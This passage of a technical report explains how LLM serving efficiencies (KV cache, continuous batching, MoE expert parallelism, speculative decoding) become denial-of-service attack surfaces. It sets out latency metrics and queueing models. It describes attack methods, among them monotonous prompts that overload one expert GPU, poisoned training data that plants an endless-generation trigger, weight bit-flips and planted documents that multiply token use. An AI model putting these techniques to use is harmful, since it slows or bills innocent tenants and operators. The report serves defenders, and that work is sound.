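# Denial-of-service attacks on LLM inference serving: how efficiency mechanisms become attack surfaces

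## How language models are served and why efficient serving can be attacked

A denial-of-service attack makes a computer service slow or unavailable to its legitimate users, commonly by flooding a network with traffic. Services that run large language models (LLMs) can also be attacked with requests that take unusually large amounts of work to answer, because the work depends on a request's content as well as its size. One short, well-formed message can take many times as much work as another, and because customers share servers, it can also delay other customers' ordinary requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares these attacks to older ones that use a few chosen inputs to push a program's hash table or text-matching routine into its slowest behaviour. Limits on the number or size of requests often fail to stop such attacks on LLM services.

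LLM services are open to these attacks because running a model is expensive. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the cost of inference (running a trained model to answer requests) determines whether a service is economically viable. To reduce this cost, operators share hardware between customers or skip work that most requests don't need.

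### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer sends a chatbot a prompt of 2,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a load balancer passes the request to one of several copies of the model. The request waits in a queue until the scheduler, the software that controls when each request runs, has room for it. The model then processes the whole prompt in parallel, in a phase called prefill. The customer sees no output until prefill ends.

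In the decode phase, which follows prefill, the model generates one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to generate the next. It repeats this until it emits a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The request stays on the server and holds its memory until then.

That memory matters a good deal. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones through a calculation known as attention, and recomputing the earlier tokens at every step would be hopelessly slow. So the server keeps two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token it has already processed. This store is the KV cache. It sits in GPU memory and its size is

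2 × bytes per number × size of a head × number of key-value heads × layers × tokens

where the heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, works this out for LLaMA 2-13B, an older open model. A single sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB. The model's own weights take 26 GB, so four such requests need more memory than the model does. Later models store less per token, but the cache still grows with every token read or written, and neither the operator nor the scheduler knows in advance how long an answer will be.

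### Why prefill and decode hit different limits

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them, and the slower of the two limits its speed. Processing B tokens at once through a layer with a D × F weight matrix takes 2BDF operations. If each weight takes up two bytes and B is small compared with D and F, the processor reads about 2DF bytes, so it does about B operations per byte.

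How To Scale Your Model compares this with a TPU v5e, a Google chip that can perform about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If a pass has fewer than 240 tokens, the arithmetic units are idle while weights arrive; above that number, computation becomes the limit. The 2,000-token prompt exceeds this threshold by itself, which is why prefill is compute-bound. In decode, each request contributes one token per step, so the server would need about 240 concurrent requests to become compute-bound.

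Attention makes it worse. Requests in a batch can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own KV cache, and during decode the processor does only about one operation per byte of cache it reads. Adding requests doesn't improve that ratio. Hence decode is bound by memory bandwidth, and the shortest possible time for one decode step at ordinary batch sizes is roughly

(number of requests × KV cache per request + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

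For LLaMA 2-13B on eight of these chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per request, the formula gives 5 milliseconds per token for a single request and 20 for each request in a batch of 16. The larger batch raises the server's total output about fourfold, from 201 to 788 tokens per second, but each customer waits about four times as long for each token. Beyond 16 requests, the chips run out of memory.

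An attacker can slow every request in a batch by submitting a long conversation, because its cache adds to the data the GPU must read from memory at each step. Hardware progress hasn't closed the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### How operators share the hardware

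Early systems used static batching, in which a group of requests started together and the slots of those that finished early stayed empty until the longest one finished. *SUN* (2026) contrasts this with continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the running batch at every step. Short requests no longer wait for long ones, and the GPU stays full.

Prefill and decode still interfere with each other on a shared machine. A long prompt that enters the batch stalls decoding for other requests while the GPU processes it. Operators can either split the prompt into chunks and interleave them with decode steps, which limits each stall, or run the two phases on separate machines, which removes this interference but requires moving the KV cache between them, as *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) explains. Separation also suits the hardware, because one request can keep a prefill GPU busy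 while a decode GPU needs tens to hundreds, according to *InfiniLoRA* (2026).

Many large models also have architectures that reduce computation. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces one large block in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, using a scoring rule explained in a later section. According to the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters in a forward pass (one run through the model). The other parameters must still be held in memory, and a model of that size won't fit on one GPU.

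Operators therefore split models across GPUs in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism slices each weight matrix so that several GPUs work on the same token. Data parallelism gives each GPU or group of GPUs its own copy of the weights and its own requests. Expert parallelism (EP) places different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) describes the common mix of data parallelism over requests, tensor parallelism for dense layers, and expert parallelism for MoE layers. In an example from vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment*, eight GPUs serve DeepSeek-V3, and each holds all the attention weights and a share of the experts.

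However, these GPUs no longer run independently. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* notes that the expert layers must synchronise during every forward pass, and that workers without requests must run empty "dummy" passes as long as any other worker is busy. If the router sends most tokens to experts on one GPU, that GPU becomes a straggler and the others idle until it finishes. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a recorded timeline of a single MoE layer.

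Later sections also cover prefix caching and speculative decoding. Prefix caching reuses the KV cache when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, so the server skips prefill for the shared part. In speculative decoding, a fast drafter proposes several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. This speeds up decode because reading the weights is the slow part, and one read can now yield several tokens. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that speculative decoding can up to double the speed.

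### The pattern behind the attacks

Each of these mechanisms saves money because ordinary traffic has some property. The attacks in this report supply traffic that lacks it.

| Mechanism | What ordinary inputs provide | What defeats the saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous batching with a shared KV cache | Moderate lengths, so memory soon comes free | Requests that hold memory for a long time |
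| MoE routing with expert parallelism | Varied tokens, which spread across experts | Tokens that the router treats alike |
| Prefix caching | Prompts with repeated beginnings | Prompts with nothing to reuse |
| Speculative decoding | Text that the drafter can predict | Text that it can't |

An operator could easily mistake the property in the MoE row for a guarantee. Developers train MoE models with an extra penalty for uneven expert use, so the load looks balanced when measured on natural text. But Huang and colleagues point out that nothing enforces this balance during serving. It holds only while the tokens reaching the router are varied.

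According to Gu and colleagues, a gap between average and worst-case performance can be attacked only if the attacker can trigger the worst case through the input. The severity of the worst case also varies. If the main model rejects every drafted token, speculative decoding loses its speedup, but the service may be no slower than one that never used it. An overloaded expert GPU is more serious because it also delays GPUs that are working normally.

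### Four kinds of harm

Papers in this field report slowdowns of different things as multiples of normal speed or time, so an operator should first check whose request got slower.

An attack that makes a model generate a very long answer often delays the attacker's own request and, in a well-run service, perhaps no one else's. Wang and colleagues found that continuous batching largely contains such attacks. Other users' time to first token often stayed nearly unchanged even when malicious requests made up a large share of the load. Slowing one stage of a request can also have a smaller effect on the total time. In the simple model that Gu and colleagues use, if a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it take A times as long, the whole request takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. For example, if a stage normally takes a tenth of the total time, making it take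 ten times as long makes the whole request take 1.9 times as long.

Slowing other tenants is the most important harm to a shared service, and a small cause can produce a large slowdown. GateDrain, an attack reviewed by Gu and colleagues, targets systems in which a small model on the user's device answers easy inputs and forwards uncertain ones to a bigger model in the cloud. It increased demand on the cloud model by a factor of 2.16. Because the cloud queue was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for innocent users rose by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on how requests arrived. These delays come from a modelled queue, so the exact factors deserve some caution, but the mechanism is ordinary queueing, which occurs in any busy LLM service.

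Server crashes are rarer. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes extreme cases in which overlong answers exhausted the GPU and brought down a service deployed locally on an NVIDIA A800. Serving frameworks normally refuse new requests or evict running ones before memory runs out, so a crash probably depends as much on the server's configuration as on the attack.

Attacks can also cause financial harm, and the contract determines who pays. The customer pays for the tokens used in an attack under pay-per-token pricing, while the provider absorbs their cost under a flat subscription. A company that builds its product on someone else's model pays for whatever its users, or the documents its product reads, cause the model to generate. Gu and colleagues cite RA-ICA, an attack that plants documents in the collection an application searches and multiplies token use by up to 13.1 while the answers stay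 correct. The company and its users may notice nothing unusual except the bill. Token billing doesn't capture the added cost of expert overload, because the attacker buys the usual number of tokens but each one takes longer to process. Huang and colleagues add that the provider may owe contractual penalties for late responses and pay for unnecessary machines rented through automatic scaling.

### Who the attacker may be

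The most likely attacker is a paying customer. Wang and colleagues model this attacker as a standard tenant who uses the public interface, knows nothing about the model's internals and can't see how full the server's memory is. This attacker can open several accounts to get around per-account limits. The main deterrent is price, which works only when the attack costs more than the damage is worth to the attacker. Another kind of attacker never contacts the service, but leaves text on a web page or in a document for someone else's application to pick up.

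A model's publisher can build the slowdown into the weights. In denial-of-service poisoning work reviewed by Gu and colleagues, tampering with less than 1% of the training data was enough to make a model generate text without end whenever a trigger appeared, and later safety training didn't remove the effect. This is a risk for any operator who downloads open weights or pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model, and accuracy checks won't reveal it.

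An attacker who can alter the server's memory can do the same to a sound model. The BitHydra attack, also in the survey by Gu and colleagues, changed between one and four bits in the weights of each of ten language models, after which the models hardly ever ended an answer on their own. Flipping bits requires physical access or a foothold on the same hardware, so for most operators this attack is far less likely than one by a hostile customer.

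A filter on incoming prompts may catch an attacker who sends strange requests, but it can't detect a fault that an attacker has put in the model's weights. A hard cap on output length stops runaway answers in both cases.

### From sponge examples to attacks on the serving system

The field began in 2020, when Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to maximize a neural network's energy use and delay. According to Gu and colleagues, both often rose about 30-fold on language models, and the response time of a commercial cloud translator rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect was much weaker on image models. A later study measured an energy increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers it tested and couldn't reproduce the original results.

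The difference has two causes. Sponge examples did most of their damage to language models by making them process and generate more tokens. They also reduced the number of zeros among a network's internal values, which increases energy use on chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip them, so the relevant effect for LLM services is the higher token count.

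Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack into training. They argued that searching for a new sponge example each time was slow, and that a defender could spot someone who kept sending similar ones. Sponge poisoning instead makes a model use more energy on every input. The attacker controls a small share of the training updates, 5% or 15% in the experiments, and uses them to reward the network for having fewer zeros while it still learns its task. The strongest result came from an image classifier trained on photographs of faces, which used 1.57 times as much energy in a chip simulator as the clean version and was no less accurate. Zero-skipping had cut the clean model's energy to 63% of what it would use without skipping, while the poisoned model used 98%, close to the most this attack could reach.

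Language models gave attackers more opportunity because the model itself determines when an answer ends. Most work in the following years tried to make answers longer. *Chatter Attack* (November 2026) increased the length of responses to a set of school mathematics problems by up to 31.5 times. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a March 2026 survey, also defines its scope by output length. It treats sponge examples as forerunners and mostly leaves out hardware scheduling.

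That boundary already looks too narrow, because Wang and colleagues attack the scheduler and Huang and colleagues attack expert routing, both of which customers share. By September, a survey by Gu and colleagues had made shared serving resources a separate category and asked when extra computation becomes a failure of the surrounding service. Few of the papers they reviewed report enough to answer that question. Researchers measure tokens, energy or seconds against baselines they choose themselves, and hardly anyone has tried to reproduce another group's results, except for one family of attacks on object detectors. Gu and colleagues also found no defence that anyone had shown to contain a hostile workload end to end.

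## Setting the latency targets that an attack would break

An operator needs to decide how fast a service should be before they can tell whether an attack has harmed it. Users notice how long an answer takes to start and how quickly the rest arrives. An attack can worsen one while barely affecting the other, so operators measure them separately.

### What operators measure

Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay from sending a request to receiving the first output token. Wang and colleagues split it into the time a request waits for the scheduler and the time the server spends on prefill, so a long TTFT can mean a full queue, a long prompt or a slow GPU. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average delay between output tokens after the first. End-to-end latency is the time the whole request takes. For an answer of n tokens,

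end-to-end latency = TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT

If the first token of a 401-token answer arrives after 1.2 seconds and the other 400 follow at 20-millisecond intervals, the user waits 9.2 seconds for the full answer.

Because TPOT is an average, it can hide a pause. If that same answer freezes for a second halfway through, its TPOT rises only from 20 to 22.5 milliseconds. Inter-token latency, the gap between one token and the next, makes the freeze obvious. Operators who run prefill and decode on the same machines need to track it because another customer's long prompt can cause this kind of pause.

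Throughput is the number of tokens or requests a server completes per second, while goodput counts only the requests that meet their latency targets. Suppose a server handles ten requests per second, and an attack leaves a backlog that adds three seconds to every TTFT. Once the backlog stops growing, the server still completes ten requests per second. But if the TTFT target is two seconds, goodput is zero, and an operator who watches only throughput won't see the problem.

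Latency figures also depend on where the operator measures them. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, notes that timing at the client includes the network round trip, while timing at the server excludes the external network. The draft also lists failed and truncated responses as an issue for latency measurements. A request rejected during an attack never gets a first token, so if the operator leaves such requests out of the statistics, rejecting most of the traffic can make the recorded TTFT look better. It's safer to count every failed request as missing the latency target.

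### Objectives and current limits

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for service quality, such as 99% of requests getting a first token within two seconds. This target limits the 99th percentile (P99) of time to first token (TTFT) to two seconds. The choice of percentile affects which attacks the operator will notice. An attack that makes one request in twenty extremely slow breaks a P99 target by a wide margin but moves the P90 much less.

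A long counting period can similarly hide a short attack. Over a 30-day month with steady traffic, a service can meet a 99% target even if every request is late during about seven of those hours, provided the rest are on time. To detect a twenty-minute attack, an operator has to compute compliance over minutes.

The MLPerf Inference benchmarks, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs to compare AI hardware and software, are a good starting point for setting realistic latency limits. In the server scenario, a load generator sends requests at random intervals. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the score is the highest arrival rate the system can sustain while 99% of requests stay within the latency limit. This score approximates maximum goodput. Some models also have an interactive scenario with tighter limits.

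The newest round, v6.1, came out in September 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian hardware news report. NVIDIA lists these limits for it:

| Model | Scenario | TTFT limit | TPOT limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 2 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |
| gpt-oss-120B | Server | 3 s | 80 ms |
| gpt-oss-120B | Interactive | 2 s | 20 ms |
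| Llama 3.1 8B | Server | 2 s | 100 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Interactive | 0.5 s | 30 ms |
| Llama 2 70B | Server | 2 s | 200 ms |

For the previous round, v6.0, MLCommons (2026) gave the same limits for DeepSeek-R1 but a TPOT of 15 milliseconds for interactive use of gpt-oss-120B, so the gpt-oss-120B limit may have changed between rounds. A TPOT of 80 milliseconds equals 12.5 tokens per second, and 15 milliseconds equals about 67.

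Tighter latency limits reduce capacity. In NVIDIA's preview results for DeepSeek-R1, a rack of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs produces about 1.18 million tokens per second under the server limits and 653,000 under the interactive ones, a drop of 44%. An operator who promises faster answers therefore needs more hardware for the same traffic, even without attacks.

These limits suit fairly short prompts, but AI agents often send much longer ones. MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark of complete services, includes coding and business tasks in which the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. In provisional results that NVIDIA (2026) published in November, 32 Vera Rubin GPUs serving the Kimi K3 model to 1,024 concurrent requests had a P90 TTFT of 4.7 seconds, at about 50 tokens per second for each user. An older system, with 48 GB300 GPUs, had a P90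 TTFT of 2.3 seconds, but with only 48 concurrent requests. Such latencies are hard to interpret without the load, so MLCommons (2026) has entrants measure at several levels of concurrency. It plots the results as steps because a smooth line between measured points could suggest performance that no one has observed. An operator setting an SLO should also measure at several levels of concurrency and record the prompt lengths and load at which the SLO applies.

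Published targets vary widely. Huang and colleagues describe a P99 TTFT under 20 seconds as common for production chatbots, citing a 2022 study of how people react to chatbot delays. This limit is about ten times as long as most of those in the table.

### What providers promise in contracts

A service-level agreement (SLA) sets penalties for missing stated service levels, and most published promises concern uptime. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, reports that when Azure OpenAI falls below 99.9% uptime in a month, Microsoft owes the customer a credit of 10% of that month's charge for the affected service. In a 30-day month, 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime. 21Vianet's *SLA for Cognitive Services*, which covers a group of AI services on Azure in China, has the same threshold and also compensates customers with credits. It offers no guarantee for the free tier.

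Promises about speed are rarer and narrower. Microsoft (2024) announced a 99% latency SLA for token generation in its Azure OpenAI service. Redress Compliance says the agreement doesn't cover throttling at high load and only partly covers latency, and then only for provisioned deployments, in which a customer reserves a fixed amount of processing capacity. OpenAI's undated help page, *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?*, says the company is still working towards publishing SLAs and asks customers with specific latency needs to get in touch. Large customers may well negotiate private terms.

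An attack that delays every answer by ten seconds may therefore cost the provider nothing under an uptime clause, because the service is still answering. The penalties that Huang and colleagues expect depend on whether the customer has a latency clause and which delay it covers. The customer can also suffer a loss that no clause covers. According to Microsoft, the throughput of a provisioned deployment depends on input and output lengths, the call rate and the share of tokens found in the cache. If hostile users of the customer's own application change that mix, the customer gets less work out of the capacity it has already paid for.

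### Which target each attack threatens

Overloaded experts lengthen TTFT first, because prefill sends thousands of tokens through the experts at once, which gives a straggler GPU much more to compute. When prefill and decode run on separate machines, requests that are already decoding may not slow down.

Exhausting memory also raises TTFT first, because new requests queue until there is room for their KV caches. Requests that already have memory slow down mainly if the scheduler preempts them, evicting them mid-run and later restoring or recomputing their caches. Wang and colleagues report that their memory attack raised average TTFT by 20 to 280 times compared with earlier attacks, but TPOT by only 1.5 to 4 times. Losing the benefit of prefix caching also lengthens TTFT.

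Failed speculative decoding raises TPOT. MLCommons allowed speculative decoding in the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test so that systems could meet its 15-millisecond limit. Suppose each pass of the main model takes 37.5 milliseconds and yields 2.5 tokens on average, for a TPOT of 15 milliseconds. If the main model rejects every drafted token, each pass yields one token and TPOT rises to 37.5 milliseconds, which misses the interactive target but still meets the 80-millisecond server target. If an operator sets a target that the system can meet only when speculation succeeds, an attacker can break it by making speculation fail.

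A crash reduces uptime and destroys the requests in progress. It is the only one of these failures that an ordinary uptime SLA clearly covers. Microsoft's announced latency guarantee, as worded, is for token generation, so an attack that delays only the first token may not breach it.

A single end-to-end latency target would miss much of this. For a 1,000-token answer at 20 milliseconds per token, doubling a one-second TTFT adds only about 5% to the total time, but the user waits twice as long for the first token. Separate alarms for TTFT and TPOT also give the operator an early clue about the source of a problem.

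### From a slowdown to missed targets

Researchers usually report an attack's effect as a latency amplification ratio, which is latency under attack divided by latency under ordinary traffic. But an operator needs to know how many requests will miss their latency target. Huang and colleagues estimate this with a log-normal distribution, in which most requests are fairly quick and a few take very long. If T is the time to first token (TTFT), then ln T follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

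Suppose 99% of requests normally meet a limit τ. In a bell curve, 99% of values lie below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so

(ln τ − μ) ÷ σ = 2.326

An attack that makes every TTFT k times longer adds ln k to every logarithm. The curve moves towards the limit but keeps its width. The limit is now only 2.326 − ln k ÷ σ standard deviations above the new mean, which gives

share of requests on time = Φ(2.326 − ln k ÷ σ)

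where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The limit τ has dropped out, so the result is the same for a two-second target and a twenty-second one.

The largest TTFT slowdown that Huang and colleagues measured on eight GPUs was a factor of 2.48. They take σ from two collections of real requests, BurstGPT (0.74) and ShareGPT (1.65). With σ = 0.74, the share of requests served on time is Φ(2.326 − ln(2.48)/0.74) = Φ(1.099) = 86.4%, so the slowdown raises the share of late requests from 1% to 13.6%. With σ = 1.65, the same slowdown raises it to 3.8%.

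| Slowdown k | On time if σ = 0.74 | On time if σ = 1.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.22 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| 1.91 | 92.7% | 97.3% |
| 2.48 | 86.4% | 96.2% |

The slowdown makes more requests late in the steadier traffic because its limit is tighter relative to the median TTFT. For 99% of requests to be on time before the slowdown, the limit must be 5.6 times the median with σ = 0.74 and 46 times the median with σ = 1.65. A slowdown of 2.48 makes a request late if it normally takes between 40% and 100% of the limit. That range includes 12.6% of requests in the steadier traffic and 2.8% in the other.

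An operator can use the formula in reverse to find how large a slowdown an attack needs. Raising the share of late requests from 1% to 5% takes a slowdown factor of about 1.7 if σ is 0.74, and about 3.1 if σ is 1.65. A safety margin also keeps more requests on time during an attack. If 99.9% of requests normally meet the limit, 3.090 replaces 2.326 in the formula, and a slowdown factor of 2.48 with σ = 0.74 leaves 96.9% of requests on time instead of 86.4%.

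Huang and colleagues state that their attack raises the violation rate from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%. They projected these rates from the formula and did not count late requests in a running service. The two ends of the range also use different traffic, with 1.4% combining the smallest slowdown in the table with ShareGPT and 13.6% combining the largest with BurstGPT.

The values of σ are also open to question, because they describe prompt lengths, not measured TTFTs. Huang and colleagues justify using prompt lengths by showing that, for one model and batches of up to 16,384 tokens, most of the computing time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. However, requests in the same batch wait for the same prefill, so a short prompt can have the TTFT of a long one. With σ = 1.65, a P99 of two seconds would also imply a median TTFT of 43 milliseconds. Network and scheduling delays alone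 could use up much of that, so real TTFTs are probably less spread out than ShareGPT's prompt lengths.

The slowdowns in the table come from batches of only hostile requests, so no innocent user's own prefill took 2.48 times as long. Innocent users would instead be delayed by waiting behind such a batch. When half of the batch was hostile, the same model slowed down by a factor of 1.61, for which the formula gives 95.4% of requests on time at σ = 0.74. The formula also assumes that the attack slows every request. If it slows only a tenth of them by the full factor of 2.48, overall compliance falls from 99% to 97.7%.

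Operators with their own logs don't need the log-normal assumption. They can multiply each recorded TTFT by k and count how many of the results exceed the limit. This captures the actual shape of the distribution, but it still assumes the attack slows each request separately.

### What queueing adds

In a shared service, a slow request also delays the ones behind it. The simplest standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which has a single server, requests that arrive at random, and service times that vary randomly around an average S. If the load ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy, then

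average wait in the queue = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

At 70% load, the average wait is 2.33 S. If an attack makes each request take 1.22 times as long to serve, the smallest slowdown in the table above, the load rises to 85.4% because the same number of requests keeps the server busy for longer. The average wait then roughly triples, to 1.22 S × 0.854 ÷ 0.146, or 7.1 S.

The effect on the target is just as large. Waiting and service together take about 2.5 times as long on average. In an M/M/1 queue that serves requests in order of arrival, only about 84% of requests now meet a limit that 99% used to meet. For the same slowdown, the log-normal formula puts that share at 98.0% or 98.6%.

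This is an illustration, not a forecast for any real service. LLM servers process many requests together, a load balancer can send traffic to other copies of the model, and prefill times don't follow the distribution assumed in the M/M/1 model. But in many kinds of queueing systems, waits grow slowly at low load and very fast near full load.

The damage therefore depends heavily on how much spare capacity the operator keeps. In the same model, a slowdown of 1.22 nearly doubles the average wait if the load starts at 50%. If it starts at 90%, the load rises to 110%, so requests arrive faster than the server can finish them and the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts. At 70% load, any slowdown above 1.43 has this effect.

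A slowdown of 2.48 is well past that point. The server could finish only about 58% of arriving requests, and the rest would pile up. After the attack, it would have only its normal 30% of spare capacity to work through the backlog. The backlog from a ten-minute attack would take about another ten minutes to clear, and customers who arrived during that time would still get late answers.

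## How far expert routing can overload one GPU

The slowdowns in the previous section came from MoE models in which some GPUs had far more expert work than others. An operator can calculate an upper limit on this imbalance from the number of experts in a layer, the number each token uses and the number of GPUs. The limit can be very high, but an attacker who doesn't know which experts are on which GPU will usually cause much less imbalance.

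### How the router chooses

Each token enters an MoE layer as a hidden state h, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The router multiplies h by a weight matrix W to get one score z per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

z = h × W

G_i = exp(z_i) ÷ (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_E))

where E is the number of experts in the layer. Only the k experts with the highest weights process the token, and the layer's output is

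y = sum of G_i × expert_i(h) over the k chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the token goes to the first two experts. Many models then rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.

These formulas don't include how busy an expert is, so if the first expert already has ten thousand tokens to process, the next token with these scores still goes there.

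### One layer under expert parallelism

Expert parallelism adds two exchanges between GPUs. Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism*, set out the steps:

1. Each GPU runs the router on its own tokens and sorts k copies of each token by expert.
2. In the dispatch step, the GPUs send these copies to whichever GPUs hold the chosen experts.
3. Each GPU runs its experts on everything it has received.
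4. In the combine step, the outputs return to the GPUs that sent the tokens, which add them up.

The combine step can't finish until the slowest GPU has run its experts, so the others wait. The overloaded GPU also has to store all the tokens it receives. In tests of a single layer with artificially skewed routing, Nguyen and colleagues found that peak memory per GPU increased as much as fourfold, which can crash a server with little free memory.

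Shahout, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *From Score Distributions to Balance*, measure the problem as

imbalance = load on the busiest GPU ÷ average load per GPU

A value of 1 means perfect balance. In their model, the time for a step is the sum of a part roughly proportional to the imbalance and the time for communication and any transfers between CPU and GPU memory. An imbalance of 4 therefore slows a request by less than a factor of four.

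The wait happens in every MoE layer, so it may not show up in each GPU's total load across layers. Suppose GPU A has 10 milliseconds of expert work in one layer and 2 in the next, while GPU B has 2 and then 10. Each does 12 milliseconds of work, but the two layers take 20 milliseconds because each GPU waits for the other once.

This affects customers in other batches too, because data-parallel workers that share experts have to synchronise. According to the documentation of SGLang, another open-source serving program, its MoE workers handle attention separately, so one can be in prefill while another decodes and a third is idle, and then exchange tokens in the expert layers. vLLM's developers warn that one request with a heavy prefill can hold up every GPU in the EP group. AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for running models on its own chips, has the same dependency between data-parallel workers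 when expert parallelism is on.

An operator can easily underestimate the size of this group. vLLM sets the expert-parallel size to the tensor-parallel size times the data-parallel size, so adding data-parallel workers also enlarges the group that waits for its slowest member. vLLM can also give each data-parallel worker its own network endpoint behind an external load balancer, which makes the workers look like separate servers even though their expert layers still run in sync.

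When expert parallelism is off, vLLM splits each expert across all the GPUs. Each GPU does an equal share of every expert's work, so uneven routing no longer overloads one GPU and makes the others wait. The GPUs still have to synchronise, and the operator loses the efficiency that expert parallelism can provide.

### Balance in training and in service

Routers don't learn to spread tokens evenly by themselves. Without a balancing mechanism in training, they tend to send most tokens to a few experts, according to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026). The training penalty mentioned earlier counteracts this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, give the form used in Google's Switch Transformer as

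balancing loss = E × (f_1 × P_1 + f_2 × P_2 + … + f_E × P_E)

where f_i is the fraction of tokens in the training batch that go to expert i, and P_i is the router's average weight for that expert over the batch. If use is perfectly even, every f and P equals 1/E and the loss is 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with full weight, the loss is E. Gradient-based training can't adjust f directly, because it is a count, but it can adjust P. The penalty pushes P down hardest for the experts with the most tokens.

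The load-balancing loss depends only on averages over a batch, so a prompt that relies on two experts adds little to it if other prompts in the batch use the remaining experts. The loss also applies only during training.

Some developers balance the load by adjusting a bias for each expert during training, but that doesn't guarantee balance during serving either. Shahout and colleagues found that DeepSeek-MoE-16b-chat, a model trained with balancing, used its experts unevenly on school mathematics problems.

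The imbalance under ordinary traffic depends on the model and the subject of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured an average imbalance of only 1.04 for Mixtral-8x7B, an older open MoE model, on four GPUs. Nguyen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on eight GPUs with mathematics questions, and one GPU received 30–35% of the load in the most uneven layers. An even share would be 12.5%, so the imbalance reached 2.4 to 2.8 without any attacker. The busiest GPU was not the one with the most popular expert, so an operator needs to measure load per GPU as well as per expert.

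Nguyen and colleagues consider mild imbalance natural, because experts specialise and a batch about one subject uses some experts more than others. An attack on such traffic therefore starts from an imbalance above 1, so the slowdown relative to normal service is smaller than the attack's imbalance alone suggests.

### Why uniform text overloads the same experts

To overload a GPU, an attacker needs the router to send many tokens to the same k experts. This happens when the tokens' hidden states are similar, because the scores of two tokens differ by (h_1 − h_2) × W, which shrinks as the hidden states get closer. In the example with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the second and third scores are 1 apart, so any other token whose scores each differ by less than 0.5 from the corresponding score goes to the same two experts.

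Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, tested this on five models with ordinary web text. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores in all five, but tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too.

Huang and colleagues measure the variety of a prompt by the dispersion of its hidden states as they enter a layer:

D = (1 ÷ N) × sum of ‖h_i − h̄‖² over the N tokens

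Here h̄ is the average hidden state and ‖h_i − h̄‖ is the distance of token i's hidden state from that average. If D is zero, all the hidden states are identical and every token goes to the same k experts. Highly repetitive text brings D close to zero. Huang and colleagues found that such text concentrated the routing at every prompt length they tried, from 100 to 16,384 tokens.

D is only a rough guide to load. It includes differences between tokens that the router's weights ignore, so a prompt with a large D can still load the experts unevenly. Tokens with tightly clustered hidden states can also split between two experts if the router scores those experts almost equally.

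Repeating a word doesn't guarantee identical hidden states, because attention mixes in the surrounding text. *OpenMoE* (2024) reported that its model always sent the same token to the same expert, whatever the context, but more recent work disputes this as a general rule. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b an everyday text and a programming text that both contained the word "apple", the two copies shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) also found that the token's identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones. Copies of a word can therefore go to different experts when the context varies, but in a monotonous prompt it varies little.

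Lack of variety in the input probably explains the overload better than the input's difference from training data, which is the cause Huang and colleagues give. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed ordinary text, the routers became less confident and weighted the experts more evenly. Shuffled text is very unlike training data but keeps its variety of words, so that difference alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the overload.

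The balancing loss gives only partial protection against this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified model, that it makes the router ignore whatever the hidden states have in common, which would otherwise pull every token towards the same experts. They found signs of this effect in gpt-oss-20b. But the tokens of a monotonous prompt also share features that aren't common across varied training text, and the loss does little to make the router ignore those.

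### The largest possible imbalance

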